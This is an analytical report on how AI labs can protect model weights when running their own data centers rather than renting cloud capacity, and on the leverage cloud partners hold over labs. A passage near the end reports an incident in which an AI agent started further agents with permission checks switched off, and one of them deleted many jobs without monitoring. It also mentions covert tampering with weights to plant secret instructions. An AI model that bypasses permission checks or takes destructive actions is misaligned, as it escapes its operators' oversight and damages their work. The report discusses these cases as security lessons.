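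Thiergart and colleagues want periodic inspections of critical hardware, using methods such as X-rays. A lab can easily arrange these for servers it owns. On a dedicated campus, the provider owns the servers and may not want a customer that is also a competitor to open its custom security hardware. Even with full access, a lab that inspects only a sample of racks can miss tampering. According to a formula in MIRI's post, if someone has tampered with 1 percent of the racks, a perfect inspection of 300 random racks has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. But a single rack may hold a complete copy of the weights, and if someone has tampered with only one rack out of 1,000, the same inspection has only a 30 percent chance of finding it. A lab therefore also needs to control who can reach the racks between inspections.

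Staffing requirements are harder to put into a contract. A lab can demand the right to reject a technician, but the technician's employer is more likely than the lab to hear about a grievance at work or a sudden change in behavior. The draft's program against insider threats combines information from human resources, lawyers and security staff. Sharing that information is difficult when the technician works for another company, and privacy law may limit what the employer can disclose. The requirements also have to cover subcontractors. At a site where a landlord, an operator and several maintenance firms all have staff, the lab may have to deal with more employers than it would at Amazon.

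The lab could avoid much of this by staffing the server hall itself and restricting everyone else to the power and cooling areas. It could negotiate this arrangement with a hyperscaler or a landlord. A hyperscaler would probably be more reluctant than a landlord, because it saves money by using the same staff and remote management systems across many sites.

Access logs are the easiest of the three to secure. A lab can install its own door readers and cameras and send the records straight to its own systems, which makes it hard for the operator to alter them afterward. The lab can also store a hash of the previous entry with each new one, so that it can detect later deletions. But it needs to know that the cameras cover every door and that nobody has moved the servers, which still requires inspection.

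A contract clause is most useful if it lets the lab do or see something itself. A provider can promise to screen its staff carefully and to pay damages if it fails to, but damages can't undo the theft of a model. The lab needs exclusive control over the server hall, the people who enter it and the records of what they do. Either a dedicated campus or a direct lease could provide this, but a lease that leaves all three to the landlord's operator might give the lab less control than a carefully negotiated campus at a hyperscaler.

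A hyperscaler's campus could even have an advantage. Under the draft, the security chief or site security manager decides whether a facility meets the standard, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such self-certification means much without a government check. A lab would be judging its own work at its own site, under pressure to open on time, whereas at a hyperscaler's campus it would be inspecting another company's work.

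Such a contract is also hard to write because there is no finished standard to cite. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training, and that, outside classified environments, data center standards rarely call for adequate protection against electromagnetic leaks. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) is still an initial draft with basic recommendations. The SL5 draft doesn't yet specify the outgoing limit, or whether an enclave needs its own building, room or rack. According to the research training program MATS, the SL5 draft's developers are working on a new version and implementation guidance, and are building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with leading labs.

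### Can a lab work this way?

Anthropic's planned experiments are the best public evidence on whether a commercial lab could operate with an air gap. According to its *Previous goals*, the company planned in early 2026 to simulate isolated networks, limited remote connections and matching physical security on a very small scale, and to measure how much they would slow its work. In May, it postponed the first phase to focus on more immediate improvements. After early discussions, it also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

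By October, Anthropic was more positive. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that the company was running workloads in prototype environments to test how much productivity it would lose. The company had looked into which systems would take longest to adapt to an air gap and had started to introduce some of the necessary controls in its real environments. It also planned to run inference in isolated environments soon.

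This is progress, but it doesn't settle the doubts from May. Inference is easier to isolate than research, because the software changes less often and fewer people need access. The October update contains no figures for lost productivity. Anthropic has not shown that it could train a leading model behind an air gap without falling behind its competitors.

Thiergart and colleagues are particularly unsure about vetting. Under the draft, everyone fills in a private version of the form the US government uses for security clearances. People in the most sensitive jobs and their references also go through interviews, and the lab repeats the screening about every 13 months. But a company can use only the records the law lets it see, and an intelligence service can prepare a recruit's background with those limits in mind. State laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely an employer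 can monitor its staff. Thiergart and colleagues therefore think labs may need government help, for example through classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers.

Ordinary government clearances would bring their own problems. Thiergart said in 2025 that the process was too slow for AI companies and that many of their technical staff were not US citizens. Nevo suggested that two federal agencies develop a faster screening process for AI staff, possibly with exceptions to employment law, and cited the nuclear industry's rules as a precedent. Hyperscalers may have an advantage because they already employ cleared staff in their classified regions.

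The government also controls some of the best equipment. The NSA certifies a stronger class of encryption device for government agencies and their contractors, and private companies can use the government's trusted chip suppliers only if they are working on a government contract. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concluded that some measures to protect research secrets from the most capable states might also require government support and years of preparation.

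Nevo doubted that anyone would build a highly secure AI data center without government support. He proposed that the government own the full-scale sites, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and run them with private partners, as it does its national laboratories. An AI lab might be better protected against a foreign state at such a site than in its own building, but have less say over who could enter.

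Timing may be a bigger obstacle than ownership. Anthropic thinks it plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, at least a year before the SL5 Task Force hopes to have its protections ready. A lab that starts designing a shielded site now could finish it after training the first model that needs one. In the meantime, in the buildings it already uses, the lab can limit outgoing data, restrict which code can access the weights and require two people for sensitive work.

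## What new risks does a lab take on when it runs its own site?

On October 19, 2026, Anthropic added physical and platform security to its safety goals, preparing for work that Amazon, Google or Microsoft used to do for it.

Both belong to a list of improvements called "Leveling up across the board". Anthropic reasons that it has to get many small things right because security is only as strong as its weakest link. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of the list. That target doesn't quite fit the reasoning, since a lab could finish 90 percent of such a list and leave the weakest link in place. Anthropic also describes its roadmap goals as public targets on which it will grade itself, rather than hard commitments.

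A plan that Anthropic published in October 2024 shows how new some of this work is. It listed 17 groups of security measures for more dangerous models. Only one was about physical security, and it consisted of searching the company's premises for listening devices and intruders and staging test break-ins. Another was about buying hardware, but it covered employees' computers and accessories, not servers. This was sensible because Anthropic's servers were in other companies' buildings.

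### The work a cloud provider used to do

When a lab controls the servers at a site, it has to arrange at least six jobs that it could assume were included when it rented from a cloud provider. The lab can do these jobs itself or pay a contractor.

| Job | What somebody now has to do | What an attacker could gain from a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guards and access | Screen staff and visitors, issue badges, watch the doors | Time alone with a server |
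| Server firmware | Check the basic software in every component, on delivery and at each start | A hidden program that survives when someone wipes the disks |
| Management network | Keep the servers' remote controls away from all other networks | Control of thousands of servers at once |
| Patching | Test and install fixes while the site is busy | Use of a flaw that is already public |
| Hardware disposal | Erase or destroy failed drives and circuit boards | Stored files, if the keys leak too |
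| Incident response | Notice an attack, contain it and preserve the evidence | More time inside |

The management network is a risk that usually gets too little attention. A typical server contains a small extra computer that lets technicians restart the server or reinstall its software remotely, even when the main processor is off. The management network connects these small computers. An attacker who gets onto it may be able to start a server with software they choose, then do the same to every other server on the site. Amazon built its Nitro hardware partly to prevent this. A lab that buys ordinary servers has to design its own way of isolating the management network and check that no contractor has connected it to an office computer for convenience.

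Patching is awkward because a large training run uses all its servers together. Firmware updates usually require a restart, so the lab has to pause the run or carry on for weeks with a known flaw. An analyst put the cost of leasing the chips at the Louisiana campus at $200 million a month, so an hour's pause there would waste about $270,000, which is very little compared with the value of a leading model. The bigger worry is a faulty update that stops the site for days, so the lab also needs spare servers to test each fix on.

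A lab that runs its own site has to dispose of failed drives itself. If the site has 50,000 drives and 1 percent of them fail each year, technicians remove about ten a week. Encryption makes a lost drive harmless as long as the keys are stored elsewhere, but someone still has to keep count of the drives, and a busy team can easily stop doing that.

Incident response may be the hardest job to divide among several companies. At a leased site, the landlord might get an alarm about a door, the operator one about a failed server, and the lab one about a strange login, and each could look harmless alone. Somebody also needs the authority to disconnect the site. A full day offline in Louisiana would waste about $6.6 million of chip time, so a night-shift engineer with a suspicion but no proof will hesitate unless the lab has settled in advance who can make that decision.

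New controls can also fail without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons were off for all the outside workers who rate its answers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's latest risk report, explains that the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. The incident didn't involve a data center or put model weights at risk, but a new site has hundreds of alarms and locks, and a lab can't know that they work unless it tests them regularly.

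### Which attackers can the labs withstand?

Anthropic's risk report, published on August 14, covers the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An appendix deals with the security of the model weights. According to the blog's summary, the protections still do not cover attacks by sophisticated insiders or by states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic wrote that no frontier AI developer, itself included, can currently withstand those attackers.

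It also expects the problem to get harder, for three reasons. Models are improving faster than defenses. Anthropic is making it harder to imitate Claude by questioning it, which makes stealing the weights more attractive. New computing capacity also keeps arriving from providers whose security varies in maturity.

A lab that moves away from the hyperscalers may depend on developers that have had less time than Amazon or Google to learn how to keep out spies. TeraWulf, Hut 8 and Cipher Mining, the developers behind several of the sites, all started out mining bitcoin, a business whose machines hold nothing comparable to model weights. Their sites may be secure now, but a lab can't rely on their record.

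The appendix lists ten security controls, as the February report did, and all of them are digital. None covers guards, doors, firmware or the management network. At least two are specific to cloud services (the restrictions on where cloud storage may hold data and the hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts), so Anthropic needs equivalents on machines without a cloud platform. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten controls, which is reasonable because they would help attackers, but it means outsiders can't judge how large the gaps are.

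OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks too. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, covers these four companies and eight others, and lists the security of model weights among the elements their policies share. The eight include Amazon and Microsoft, which host other companies' models. But covering weight security doesn't mean the companies hold themselves to the same standard, and a company can promise strong protection in its framework without showing that anyone has tested that protection against an intelligence service.

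Google, Meta and xAI already run their own sites. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter post, puts frontier AI companies in general at about RAND's SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. If that also holds for these three, years of running data centers have not made them secure enough to stop a state. The estimate is one commentator's judgment rather than the result of an inspection, but it agrees with the security reviews that reportedly put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below.

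### Building quickly

Anthropic won't commit alone to the security it recommends for the whole industry, because if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A lab building a data center faces the same competitive pressure. Delaying the Louisiana campus for two weeks to inspect its walls, cables and servers would cost about $90 million in lost computing, at the analyst's price, and the lab would have no visible benefit to justify the delay if the inspectors found nothing.

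Construction brings in many people the lab doesn't know. Electricians, welders and cable installers see the floor plan and work inside walls and ceilings that other workers later close up. Large campuses usually open in stages, so one hall may already hold model weights while builders are still working next door. The lab can fence off the construction area and give builders a separate entrance, but the halls may still share a power supply, cooling pipes and network ducts.

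Outside workers keep entering the site after it opens. Shah and Feldman (2026) write in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that short-term local contractors often do the routine maintenance in shared data centers, where they constantly swap servers. A contractor who comes for three weeks is hard to vet because a serious background check may take longer than the job. The lab can have employees escort contractors, but this takes trusted staff away from other work.

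Outside workers have already exploited their access to Anthropic's systems. In April 2026, workers at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to its models, including the restricted Mythos Preview. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, they could reach that model for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about it, and they did not get any model weights. Data labelers have much less access than technicians in a server hall.

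Anthropic also has more work to do on vetting its own people. According to the archive of its former goals, in February 2026 it listed a trial of continuous vetting for high-risk jobs as a candidate for ambitious security research. By April it had chosen two other projects, the isolated research environment and a method of verifying a model's outputs. It may be working on vetting outside that research, but each new site will increase the need for it.

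A lab in a hurry may also have less control over its equipment. Normally, a lab worried about tampering chooses the manufacturer, follows the shipment and tests a sample, but when equipment is scarce, it may have to take what is available. A company that takes over another buyer's order, as Anthropic did with its gas generators, gets machines that somebody else specified. Modern generators have electronic controls, and an attacker who gets into those can turn off the power, although a generator can't leak model weights by itself.

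The lab also has to hire engineers who can secure firmware and management networks at very large sites. Many of the people with this experience work at the hyperscalers, which are also expanding and can match most salaries. A lab can recruit some of them, but the new team won't have years of experience working together, and the first large incident at the site will probably be the first they have handled as a team.

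If a large campus is late, a lab may fill the gap with smaller sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, which together need more guards. Replacing one gigawatt would take 40 sites of 25 megawatts. If each site needs three guard posts around the clock, and each post takes 4.2 employees, the lab or its landlords need about 500 guards, compared with 84 for a single campus with 20 posts. A thief also needs only one copy of a model, and even a small site can hold many. If each chip and its share of the other equipment draw two kilowatts, a 25-megawatt site has 12,500 chips, enough for 1,250 complete copies of a two-terabyte model at ten chips each.

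### Shared buildings

Colocation, in which a lab keeps its own servers in a building it doesn't control, is the weakest of the common arrangements against state attackers. The lab loses the cloud provider's protection and has to look after firmware, patches and logs itself, as it would at its own site. But it doesn't get the privacy of its own site, because strangers have legitimate reasons to be in the building.

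Sara Shah, a former national security official at the US Commerce Department, and Tal Feldman, a law student who worked on AI for several federal agencies, argued against colocation in September 2026. They warned that a Chinese company could rent the rack next to an American lab's instead of hacking the lab. The company's staff would have badges and a reason to visit. Someone with regular access could get around keycard doors, cameras and logs, plant a spying device nearby, or replace a component with one that sends data elsewhere. Chinese companies are also subject to Beijing's intelligence laws, so even an honest tenant might be forced to spy.

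According to Shah and Feldman, colocation accounts for more than 90 percent of public data centers worldwide but only about a fifth of global computing capacity. The two figures have different bases, but together they suggest that most shared buildings are fairly small. This weakens Shah and Feldman's scenario of a company training its most advanced models inches from a Chinese tenant, since training at that scale fills whole buildings. A lab is more likely to use a shared building to answer customers' questions in a distant city. That still requires a complete copy of the weights, which may fit in a single rack.

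They also mention flaws in virtualization software and AI chips that let one tenant look into another's systems. These flaws matter most when two customers use the same server, as in a public cloud. In colocation, each company has its own servers, and the digital risk comes more from shared systems, such as cooling controls and network connections.

Shah and Feldman don't describe any case in which a spy stole data through a shared building. Their main example is a Chinese-owned data facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming, which US officials shut down in 2024 because they feared surveillance of the base, not of another tenant. Spying through a shared building is still plausible, because a tenant could get in more easily than the fake janitors at the London bank did. A lab should treat a hostile neighbor as a realistic danger, though there is little public evidence for it.

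The shortage of space makes it harder for tenants to choose whom they share a data center with. Vacancies have been close to zero for three years, and Chinese and American companies are looking for space in the same parts of Southeast Asia. Tenants accept whatever space is available, and landlords rarely advertise who their other tenants are.

American rules offer little help. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of customers who use their servers to train AI. A January 2025 rule restricted where companies could store model weights and set safeguards for the data centers holding them. Shah and Feldman describe both as effectively dead. The government also drafted restrictions on selling Chinese equipment to US data centers, then shelved them in early 2026 to avoid antagonizing Beijing after a dispute over rare earths.

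Even in force, these rules would have left gaps. A cloud provider's checks on its own customers don't reveal who rents the next cage in a colocation building. One safeguard in the 2025 rule was to keep weights on separate servers from other companies' data, which colocation tenants already do. Shah and Feldman would prefer baseline standards for access, staff screening and incoming hardware. They point out that the government can already block foreign ownership of data centers and ban equipment from adversaries. Those powers don't cover a landlord in Kuala Lumpur. There, the lab has to protect itself through a lease that gives it the names of the other tenants and a veto over new ones, or by renting the whole floor.

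A lab that directly leases an entire building doesn't share its server hall with other tenants. Tenants elsewhere on the campus may still depend on the same substation, which matters more for outages than for theft.

### Sabotage and outages

A state that can't steal a model may instead try to stop its rival from building one by attacking the data center. The Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's Middle Eastern facilities in March 2026 show that states are willing to attack data centers. Amazon's customers can in principle keep copies of their work in another region and carry on there, but a lab that does all its training on one campus has no other site where it can continue.

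Spreading a model across several sites helps against sabotage but makes theft easier. Suppose each site has a 2 percent chance per year of having the model's weights stolen and a 2 percent chance of a disaster that closes it, and that the sites' risks are independent. If the lab goes from one site to five that all hold the same model, the chance of at least one theft rises from 2 percent to almost 10 percent, while the chance of losing every site falls from 2 percent to practically zero. This is because a thief has to succeed at only one site to end the model's secrecy, whereas all five must close to stop the lab completely. As the drone strikes show, the risks may not be independent, because an attacker who can hit one site may hit several in the same area.

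A lab that loses a campus can keep most of its service running, because customers' questions can go to any other site with a copy of the model. A training run is much harder to split between distant sites, so a single fire at a substation could stop it for weeks. Large electrical transformers are made to order and can take a long time to replace.

The danger depends more on a site's size than on who controls it. Amazon's Project Rainier also uses a great many chips for one lab, and a well-placed attack there would hurt Anthropic as badly as an attack on a building it leased itself. A hyperscaler has the advantage of other campuses and repair crews. It might offer replacement capacity, although AI chips are scarce and other customers would be using most of them.

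A lab can protect its progress by sending a recent copy of the weights to another location. The copy is one more thing to steal, but it can stay encrypted because nobody needs to run it, and the lab can keep the key elsewhere. Restoring the copy saves the work already done, but the lab still needs tens of thousands of chips to continue.

An attacker might covertly sabotage a model by changing its weights so that it gives bad advice or obeys secret instructions. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether the answers its systems produce really come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company added digital signatures to all of its internal model traffic, which have caught one very rare and harmless error. Such a check should reveal if someone replaced the weights at a single site, but it can't reveal sabotage during training, because the official weights would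 already contain the damage.

The lab's own software can also cause an outage. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks turned off, one of which deleted a large number of jobs. Monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the new agents, so Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

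The same mistake could happen on rented machines. But on a platform the lab wrote itself, no cloud provider sets limits, and the lab alone decides what an agent may delete or switch off. AI agents will probably do much of the administration. By February 2026, Anthropic was using Claude Opus 4.6 widely in model training and security, sometimes without a human operator, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). An agent that administers a data center works much faster than a human administrator and needs at least as much supervision.

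### Running old and new sites together

In the next few years, a lab like Anthropic will use both cloud providers and its own sites. Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* starts from the premise that weights are at most as secure as the companies that hold them. This premise applies separately to the lab and to each cloud provider that holds the weights.

Suppose a lab keeps the same weights at four cloud sites, each with an independent 1 percent chance of theft per year.

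| Where the weights are | Chance of at least one theft per year |
| --- | --- |
| Four cloud sites | 3.9 percent |
| Four cloud sites and a lab-run site with the same risk | 4.9 percent |
| Four cloud sites and a lab-run site with half the risk | 4.4 percent |
| Only a lab-run site with half the risk | 0.5 percent |
| Only a lab-run site with three times the risk | 3.0 percent |

Adding a site makes theft more likely, however secure the site is, if the other copies stay where they are. Replacing the other sites can reduce the risk even if the new one is less secure than any of them. In this example, a lab-run site holding the only copy could be almost four times as risky as a single cloud site and still reduce the overall risk. The percentages are invented and, as with cloud regions, the real risks are partly linked. But the example suggests that the number of copies can matter more than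 who runs the building.

A lab would also get most of this benefit by keeping its most sensitive model at a single dedicated campus run by Amazon, and it wouldn't have to learn to run a data center. Its own site has a clear advantage only if it is better protected than that campus, or if the lab is worried about the cloud provider itself.

A lab can centralize its weights on secured servers, as RAND notes, but it first has to find all the old copies. These may include the finished model, versions saved during training, lower-precision versions that are cheaper to run, and variants made for experiments. If the lab encrypted every copy with keys it controls, it can make the leftover files useless by destroying the keys. Otherwise it has to rely on each provider to delete the files, including backups, and it can't easily prove that a provider has done so. Deleting the files also doesn't help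 if someone has already stolen a copy.

The lab will mostly not want to withdraw copies of the models it sells, because customers need them in many places. A realistic policy would run publicly available models at both cloud sites and the lab's own, accepting the risk this brings, but keep an unreleased model that can do valuable research at one site. Researchers elsewhere would send that model questions instead of getting their own copies.

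A new site is probably most vulnerable just after it opens, when builders are still around, the staff are new and nobody has tested the alarms under pressure. That is also when the lab most wants to use it, because every idle day is expensive. The lab could start with work that a thief would gain little from, such as preparing public data or running older models, while its own testers try to break in. It also has to extend its monitoring to the new site. Anthropic wants central records of all its critical AI development activities by January 2027, with AI searching them for suspicious behavior, and those records should include the door readers, server controls and contractors' systems that each new site adds. The lab should move its most valuable model in only after the site has been tested and the monitoring covers it, and should then delete the copies left elsewhere.

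## What power do cloud partners hold over a lab, and how much of it does ownership remove?

A lab may want its own data centers not only to protect its model weights but also to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent computers to AI labs, own shares in them, sell their models and compete with them. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that these suppliers could put their own computing needs first and use what they learn about Anthropic to compete with it.

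The best public source on these relationships is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law. The staff obtained internal documents on three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The documents only go up to September 2024, and the staff removed many details, so readers often can't tell which partnership a term belongs to. The staff did not judge whether anyone had broken the law.

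### How a partner can put pressure on a lab

A cloud partner's most immediate power over a lab is its control of scarce computing capacity, because a lab without chips can't train its next model or serve new customers. In late 2023, AI developers waited months to rent AI chips from the major clouds, and in 2024 Microsoft and Amazon said publicly that they were short of AI capacity. A cloud company that is short of capacity has to choose between giving new chips to a lab and using them for its own products.

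Price matters less than capacity at the moment. Parekh cites estimates that the Louisiana campus could bring Anthropic $1.3 billion a month in revenue, against $200 million a month to lease the chips. A month's delay would then cost Anthropic about $1.1 billion, as much as paying 10 percent more for the chips for four and a half years. This assumes that Anthropic would use the whole campus to serve paying customers, but even if the true figure is half as large, a delay would hurt Anthropic far more than a higher price.

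FTC staff found that cloud partners gave some labs much larger discounts than they advertised to the public. In return, the labs promised to spend a large part of their partners' investments on those partners' clouds. By January 2025, for example, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud.

Anthropic's commitments are now far larger. The table shows the minimum payments in its amended prospectus of November 2, 2026, and the yearly averages that Sean (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

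| Cloud company | Minimum payment | Period | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the computers. It can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it, and parts of the Microsoft contract only if Microsoft breaches it or hasn't delivered the capacity. If Anthropic moved its existing work from these clouds to its own sites, it could have to pay for both. It can avoid this by leaving existing work where it is and putting new work elsewhere. Parekh cites a projection that Anthropic's capacity will grow from 5 gigawatts in 2026 to more than 15 in 2028, so there should be plenty of new work.

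The cloud companies depend on the labs too. The minimum Anthropic must pay Amazon equals about 19 percent of all the future spending AWS customers had committed to by the end of September 2026, according to Sean. Losing a customer of that size would hurt Amazon, but it could probably find other uses for the machines while chips are scarce. One cloud company wrote in an internal document, which FTC staff read, that it could rent the equipment to others or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

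Some contracts also restrict a lab's dealings with other companies. Exclusive hosting requires the lab to run its work on the partner's cloud. A right of first refusal is looser: the lab can seek other offers but must give the partner the chance to supply the capacity before buying it elsewhere. Parity clauses restrict how the lab sells its models. FTC staff found at least one contract that effectively stopped a lab from releasing a new model before it was available on the partner's cloud, or from reserving a better version for its direct customers.

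Shareholdings give the partner part of the lab's profits and sometimes a say in its decisions. At least one cloud company had a right to advance notice of its partner lab's important decisions, and Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic's valuation has since more than doubled. But Anthropic has a class of non-voting shares, held mainly by its business partners. After Anthropic's stock market listing, a company set up by the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the board, according to Anthropic. Amazon probably gets more influence from the money it has yet to invest, up to $20 billion, than from the shares it already has.

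Rights to a lab's technology can let a cloud partner continue the work without the lab. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". Similarly, on a smaller scale, another cloud company described its partnership as a bridge until its own model became competitive, and another planned to train its models on its partner's outputs. Some cloud companies also learned about their partner's business. One saw weekly revenue figures, and one called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" for predicting what computers AI would need.

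The partner may also control access to customers. DoorDash, for example, uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock for its voice assistant. The lab reaches more businesses this way, but the cloud company keeps the account, and the two share revenue in ways that vary by partnership. A lab that leaves a partner's marketplace may lose customers who want to stay with the partner.

Finally, software can tie a lab to the partner's chips. To run a model fast, engineers write low-level programs that fit a particular chip's memory and arithmetic units. A program tuned for Amazon's Trainium won't run on Google's TPUs, so a lab that switches has to rewrite and retest it. Cloud companies know this, and one saw its partnership partly as a way to keep a major lab from training its models only on a competitor's chips. Anthropic has limited the problem by running its models on four families of chips, from Amazon,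 Google, Nvidia and AMD.

### OpenAI's way out of exclusive hosting

OpenAI has gone further than any other lab in reducing a cloud partner's power over it. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its only cloud provider. It then built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use, which in 2020 was one of the five largest publicly known. Their renewed partnership in 2023 required Microsoft's cloud, Azure, to run all of OpenAI's research, products and services for developers, so a data center of its own would have been almost useless to OpenAI.

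In January 2025, Microsoft loosened the arrangement by letting OpenAI get new capacity elsewhere, but kept a right of first refusal. On the same day, OpenAI and several partners announced Stargate, a plan for very large data centers in the United States.

In October 2025, the companies changed the terms again so that OpenAI could become a for-profit business. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI said it would spend $250 billion on Azure, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's models and technology until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined point at which AI would match people at most work. OpenAI could now rent computers from any provider, but it still couldn't freely sell its models through other clouds.

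Amazon then made that restriction harder to keep. In February 2026, it agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with AWS, according to the news site index.vn. In April, OpenAI's chief revenue officer complained in a memo that the Microsoft partnership held back OpenAI's sales to large companies.

OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms on April 27. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud, according to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*. Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's products will still appear first on Azure, unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to.

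In return for its concessions, Microsoft no longer has to give OpenAI a share of the revenue when it resells OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). These payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap.

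OpenAI therefore gained its freedom mainly by renegotiating with Microsoft, and other suppliers strengthened its position in the later talks. It couldn't have added suppliers first, because its contract didn't allow that. Once Microsoft had permitted other hosts, Amazon's money gave OpenAI a good reason to push for the right to sell elsewhere, and probably convinced Microsoft that OpenAI had an alternative.

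OpenAI's own sites played a much smaller part. OpenAI agreed to lease the Ohio site in August 2026, four months after Microsoft gave up the last of its exclusive rights. The Stargate plans may have helped earlier by showing that OpenAI could get capacity from others, but that is closer to adding suppliers than to owning data centers.

### Ownership as a bargaining position

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) sets out an economic theory of what ownership adds to a contract. Hart and John Moore developed it further in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990).

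Grossman and Hart observe that no contract can cover everything. A lab and a cloud provider can agree on a number of chips, a price and a delivery date. But over ten years, questions will come up that neither foresaw, such as whose jobs stop during a power shortage, or whether to replace working chips with a faster type. If the contract doesn't settle the question, the owner of the equipment decides. Grossman and Hart call this a residual right of control. The right is valuable even if the owner never uses it, because it affects what each company could do if the two fell out, and therefore what each can demand while they still work together.

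Suppose a lab and a cloud provider can earn 100 by working together. If they can't agree, the provider can rent its computers to another customer and earn 30, while the lab can find only enough capacity elsewhere to earn 10. Working together therefore earns them 60 more than the 40 they would earn separately. If they split this gain equally, each gets what it would earn separately plus 30, so the lab ends up with 40 and the provider with 60.

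Now suppose the lab has its own site and could earn 30 without the provider, so cooperation is worth only 40 more than separation. Each side gets its fallback plus half of that, or 20, so both end up with 50. The lab gains 10 even though it still rents the same computers from the same provider.

As a formula, with *V* for the joint value, *L* for the lab's fallback and *P* for the provider's:

Lab's share = (*V* + *L* − *P*) / 2

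Raising the lab's fallback by 20 therefore increases its share by only 10. If maintaining the site as a fallback costs more than 10, the lab would be better off without it, unless the site has another use.

The lab could get the same 50 without its own data center if it had an offer from another cloud company that would let it earn 30. OpenAI's deal with Amazon probably worked roughly like this.

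A chip shortage can cancel the benefit of owning a site. If demand for chips grows until the provider could earn 50 by renting to someone else, the lab's share falls back to 40 even with its own site. This helps explain why a lab might build data centers during a shortage and still feel no less dependent.

Grossman, Hart and Moore were mainly interested in how ownership affects investment. Suppose the lab could spend 12 on software for the provider's chips, which would raise the joint value from 100 to 120. If the lab can't use the software anywhere else, it gets half of the extra 20 and loses 2 after paying the 12. It won't write the software, although the two companies together would gain 8. If the lab has the same kind of chips at its own site, the software also raises its fallback by 20. The lab then keeps the whole 20 and gains 8, so it writes the software.

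But if the lab owns the equipment, the provider gains less from improving it and may put less effort into doing so. In this theory, the side whose investment matters most should own the asset. A lab has excellent software engineers and little experience with substations, so it would make sense for the lab to control the servers and leave the building to someone else. Anthropic's direct leases come fairly close to this arrangement.

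A lease gives a tenant only some of an owner's rights. The tenant can decide what happens to the servers until the lease ends, except where the landlord has reserved the decision.

### Which kinds of pressure does a lab's own site relieve?

| Source of the partner's power | Effect of a lab-run site | What else can reduce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce capacity | Reduces it for the work that fits on the site | More suppliers |
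| Price | Reduces it, unless minimum payments make the lab pay twice | Competing offers |
| Exclusivity and first refusal | None, and the contract may keep the lab from using the site | Renegotiation |
| Shareholdings | None | Shares without votes |
| Rights to technology | None | An end date for the license |
| Knowledge of the lab's business | Some, because the partner sees less of the lab's computing | Narrower reporting duties |
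| Sales through the marketplace | None | Direct sales and other marketplaces |
| Software for the partner's chips | None if the site uses the same chips | Software for several kinds of chips |

A lab-run site helps most with capacity and price, but it leaves the lab responsible for idle machines. When a lab rents, its cloud provider can give those machines to another customer. A lab with its own site has to find other work for them. Sid Nag, an analyst who spoke to Fierce Network about Anthropic's plans, described this as an upfront risk that a lab takes in the hope of lower costs later.

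Most of the other rows concern agreements that have little to do with where the servers are. Microsoft can use OpenAI's technology through 2032 even if OpenAI trains every new model in Ohio. Customers who want Claude through Bedrock will still go to Amazon after Anthropic opens its Kentucky campus. Owning a site may even strengthen a lab's tie to Google, because a lab that fills its building with Google's TPUs has more reason to write software for them (chipmakers also have power over labs).

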